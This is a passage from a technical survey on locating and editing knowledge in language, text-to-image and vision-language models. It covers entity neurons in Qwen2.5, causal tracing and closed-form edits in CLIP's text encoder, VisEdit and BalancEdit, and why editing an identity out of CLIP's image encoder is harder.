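When the key is a single photograph, the stranger receives more of the edit than Keller does in profile. Averaging removes the effect of pose but barely reduces the stranger's share of the edit. In the last column, $C$ has diagonal entries 16, 1 and 1 because portraits use the first direction heavily. The stranger's share then falls to 20%. The sample used to estimate $C$ for a face edit would therefore have to contain many portraits.

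The example assumes that the layer already has a direction for Keller's identity. An early layer that represents edges and colours probably has none, and no choice of $C$ can create one. A later layer is more likely to have one.

### Neurons that stand for an entity

Language models seem to identify a named entity early. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity. They wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

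$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}.$$

This score favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 13.5.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions, "Power" and "Saw", are ordinary words as well as titles. Most misspellings of Barack Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the name of Paris, written in several scripts, also led to a single neuron of its own.

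Yona and colleagues then suppressed each neuron and asked the model about the matching entity. Suppressing Obama's neuron reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In 131 of the 200 cases, suppression impaired recall of the matching entity without generally disrupting the model. This happened less often for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82), though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

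To test the reverse, they took 109 questions that the model could answer when the entity's name was included, replaced the name with "X", and activated the entity's neuron at that position. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

To suppress a neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by negative numbers down to −3. This pushes the model away from the entity instead of just switching the neuron off, so the 131 cases don't show that deleting the neuron would be enough. In the reverse test, they chose the best activation strength for each entity, which could inflate the score. Some entities also share a neuron, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, or Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

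The result also varies greatly between models. In four models from other families, only 33 to 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and the top neurons were usually deeper and more spread out. Language models in general therefore don't have one dependable neuron per entity.

The nearest counterpart in CLIP to the Qwen2.5 neurons is the Trump neuron, a multimodal neuron that also responds to Mike Pence. It is near the end of the network, whereas the Qwen2.5 neurons are near the beginning. This difference is partly due to where researchers looked, since the work on multimodal neurons concentrated on the last convolutional layer. But a late position also makes sense because an image encoder must first assemble a face from pixels, while a language model can look up a name almost at once from a few tokens.

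The evidence also differs in kind, because the studies of CLIP show which images activate a person's neuron but don't measure whether suppressing it impairs recognition of that person alone. Yona and colleagues' procedure would transfer easily to CLIP. Researchers would score its hidden units on varied photographs of Keller, suppress the highest-scoring one, and test the model on photographs of her, her colleagues and her look-alikes.

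### CLIP's text encoder as a middle case

The image generator Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so researchers have used the generated pictures to trace and edit that encoder. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to the subject of a prompt and measured how well the generated picture matched the prompt. They tested objects, artistic styles, colours and actions, and in all four cases only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, restored the picture.

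They edited that layer's output matrix $W$ with a formula. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they paired the layer's input for his name, $k_i$, with an output $v_i$ taken from a caption that doesn't mention him, and solved

$$\min_W\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The solution is MEMIT's update with $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$. The edit therefore stays small, but contains no information about which directions other concepts use.

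Basu and colleagues' edit took under a second. When they changed the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing ten concepts together worked about as well as removing one. The same edit failed in self-attention layers 1 to 11, which they took as evidence that tracing had found the right place.

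Yet edits to other parts of the same text encoder also succeed. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) applied ROME's rank-one update to the encoder's MLP layers and got the best results in layer 7 or 9, depending on the dataset. So the failure of edits to layers 1 to 11 in the other experiment applies only to self-attention layers edited in that way. As Hase and colleagues found for GPT-J, an edit can succeed far from the location that tracing identifies.

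Arad and colleagues kept ROME's way of finding the key. Its way of finding the value didn't work well, so they looked for a value that moves the output for an edited phrase $s$, such as "The Prince of Wales", towards the output for a target $x_1$, such as "Prince William":

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\frac{e^{d(E_v(s),\,E(x_1))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{d(E_v(s),\,E(x_j))}}.$$

Here $E$ is the original encoder, $E_v$ is the encoder with $v$ inserted at the chosen layer and token, and $d$ is the distance between two outputs. The other texts $x_2,\dots,x_N$ include the old answer, "Prince Charles", and unrelated captions. The fraction shrinks when the edited phrase moves closer to the target than to the other texts.

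They tested the method on 100 edits to roles and appearances. The generated picture showed the new answer 93.4% of the time for the edited phrase and 86.8% of the time for related prompts. Pictures of similar subjects that should not have changed, such as Prince Harry, were correct 95.4% of the time, compared with 99.4% before the edit. Ninety edits in a row worked almost as well as single ones. Edits to facial features were less precise and sometimes turned the face into someone else's. They also tried using images instead of text as the target, but text generally worked better.

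*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the tracing result. It found the single decisive place again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in two newer generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type text encoders, while DeepFloyd uses T5, a text encoder in which every token can draw on every other token.

The 2024 paper therefore moved the search to the image generator's cross-attention layers, where the picture takes in information from the prompt. The researchers gave a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the concept and left the rest unchanged. In SD-XL, three of the 70 layers were enough to control style. Closed-form edits to such layers worked in the Stable Diffusion models, including SD-XL, but worked less well in DeepFloyd. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the attention in DeepFloyd's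 T5 text encoder, which they say leaves essential information about a subject in the tokens after its name too. An edit based on the last token of the name misses that information.

It is also uncertain whether the first self-attention layer stores knowledge. *TIE* (2026) uses attention in this layer to measure how strongly the encoder ties an attribute, such as a colour, to the right object. The layer could therefore be decisive because it joins words into a phrase that later layers need. If so, restoring it repairs the subject's name but doesn't show where the encoder stores knowledge of the subject.

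Attention also weakens the protection of other concepts. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) removes concepts with an edit that should leave other concepts untouched, but finds small, consistent deviations in them. It attributes these partly to self-attention, which mixes information from surrounding words into each token, so the vectors the model processes are no longer exactly the ones the edit protected. A null-space edit to an image encoder has the same problem when altered patches feed into the CLS token.

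### Models that take a picture and a question

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, examined how image tokens influence the answers of LLaVA and similar models. First they measured how much each layer's output at the last token favoured the correct word, and found that deep layers contributed most. Then they added noise to one image token at a time and measured the change in a layer's attention output at the last token:

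$$\text{contribution}=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde{\mathbf a},\mathbf a)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the original attention output and $\tilde{\mathbf a}$ is the output after adding noise. In the deep layers, the most influential tokens were in the part of the picture that the question asked about. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers gather the question at the last token, which deeper layers then use to collect the answer from the picture.

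In CLIP's own encoder, Kumar S and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's influence and its position on the object. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' findings on LLaVA. A question can direct LLaVA's language model to one region, whereas CLIP's image encoder processes the picture before any caption or question can affect it. The measurements also differ, since Chen and colleagues mainly present heat maps of individual examples, while Kumar S and colleagues report a correlation across many pictures. Kumar S and colleagues also found low correlations in LLaVA, so the contrast isn't simply between two architectures.

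Chen and colleagues' editor, VisEdit, inserts a trained module between two layers of the language model. The module rewrites the image tokens, mainly those relevant to the question in the edit. The table gives results, in per cent, for placing the module at different layers of BLIP2-OPT, another model that answers questions about pictures.

| Layer | Edited question correct | Correct for a similar picture | Unrelated picture questions unchanged |
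|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| 15 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 92.2 |
| 19 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 92.3 |
| 25 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 88.6 |
| 30 | 86.2 | 83.6 | 86.0 |

Chen and colleagues had chosen layer 19 for their module from the attribution results, and it gave the best scores. Moving the module between layers 0 and 25 changed success on the edited question by less than 4 points, but it changed how well the edit preserved answers to other picture questions by up to 8 points. In SLUG's layer comparison, the choice of layer also affected damage more than removal, and the gap was much larger.

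An edit to such a model can also produce the intended answer regardless of the picture. In *BalancEdit*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of editing a model to answer "Lenovo" instead of "HP" when asked for the brand of an HP computer. They tried MEND, which uses a trained network to calculate weight changes, and IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt. After either edit, the model also answered "Lenovo" for a Dell computer and even for a black image. The edits had evidently attached the new answer to the question rather than the picture. A third editor, GRACE, had too narrow an effect, changing the answer for the original photograph but not for another picture of an HP computer.

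Guo and colleagues' method stores each edit separately and applies it only to inputs within a certain distance of the original input. It sets that distance using two examples: a reworded question, which the edit should cover, and a black image, which it should not affect. On MiniGPT-4 with their harder question set, the method corrected every edited answer and 76.5% of answers about related images, but kept only 53.1% of unrelated answers unchanged.

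CLIP's image encoder receives no question, so an edit to it can't use this shortcut. It could instead attach Keller's new label to whatever her portraits have in common, such as a plain background. A black image would be a useful control here too. Zero-shot classification always returns a name, even for a black image, so the test would have to compare the image's similarity to each name before and after the edit.

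### Where the differences come from

ROME's formula works in CLIP's text encoder, which was trained with the same contrastive loss as the image encoder and outputs vectors in the same space. So neither the loss nor the vector output explains the lack of rank-one edits in image encoders.

The direction of attention is a more likely architectural obstacle. In GPT models and CLIP's text encoder, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, whereas in T5 and vision transformers it can draw on any token. The trouble in DeepFloyd suggests that this two-way attention causes difficulties even when the input is text. But DeepFloyd is only one model, and Raunak and Menezes got ROME to work in a few encoder layers of a translation model, where attention is also two-way. Two-way attention therefore probably makes a good key harder to find, but not impossible.

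Another architectural difference is that the image encoder produces its output without access to the question or caption. VisEdit can focus on the part of the image that a question concerns, whereas an edited CLIP has to produce one vector that works for every caption later compared with it.

A person can look many different ways, which would be a problem in any architecture because it comes from the type of knowledge being edited. The edits also have different aims. ROME usually changes a fact about a subject that the model can still identify, while removing Keller from CLIP changes the identification itself. Removing Keller is therefore more like suppressing an entity neuron than like editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris.

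Language models' apparent advantage comes partly from easier tests. The rewordings used to test ROME keep the subject's name, so they resemble photographs of Keller in the same pose with a new background. A photograph of Keller in profile is more like a sentence that describes someone without naming them, and ROME's edits tended to fail on such sentences.

The results also depend on which unrelated questions are tested. Guo and colleagues compared a dataset with random unrelated questions to their own, whose unrelated questions are closer in meaning to the edit. In MiniGPT-4, MEND left 68.8% of unrelated answers unchanged with the random questions and 36.2% with the closer ones. In BLIP-2, the figures were 69.4% and 28.9%. The datasets also differ in other ways, so not all of the drop is due to the closer questions.

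The same baseline can produce very different results in two papers. Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both fine-tuned a late language layer of BLIP2-OPT on what appears to be the same question set. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning corrected 24.9% of the edited answers and left 89.6% of the answers to unrelated picture questions unchanged. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning corrected almost 100% of the edited answers and left 0.3% of the unrelated ones unchanged. The difference probably comes from how strongly each group trained the layer, which is unrelated to whether a model handles images or language.

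The disagreement about whether locating helps also comes partly from differences in method. Hase and colleagues tested causal tracing in language models, while SLUG's comparison on CLIP tested layer selection based on gradients. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from that of the method by running both methods on CLIP's text and image encoders, with random layers as a control.
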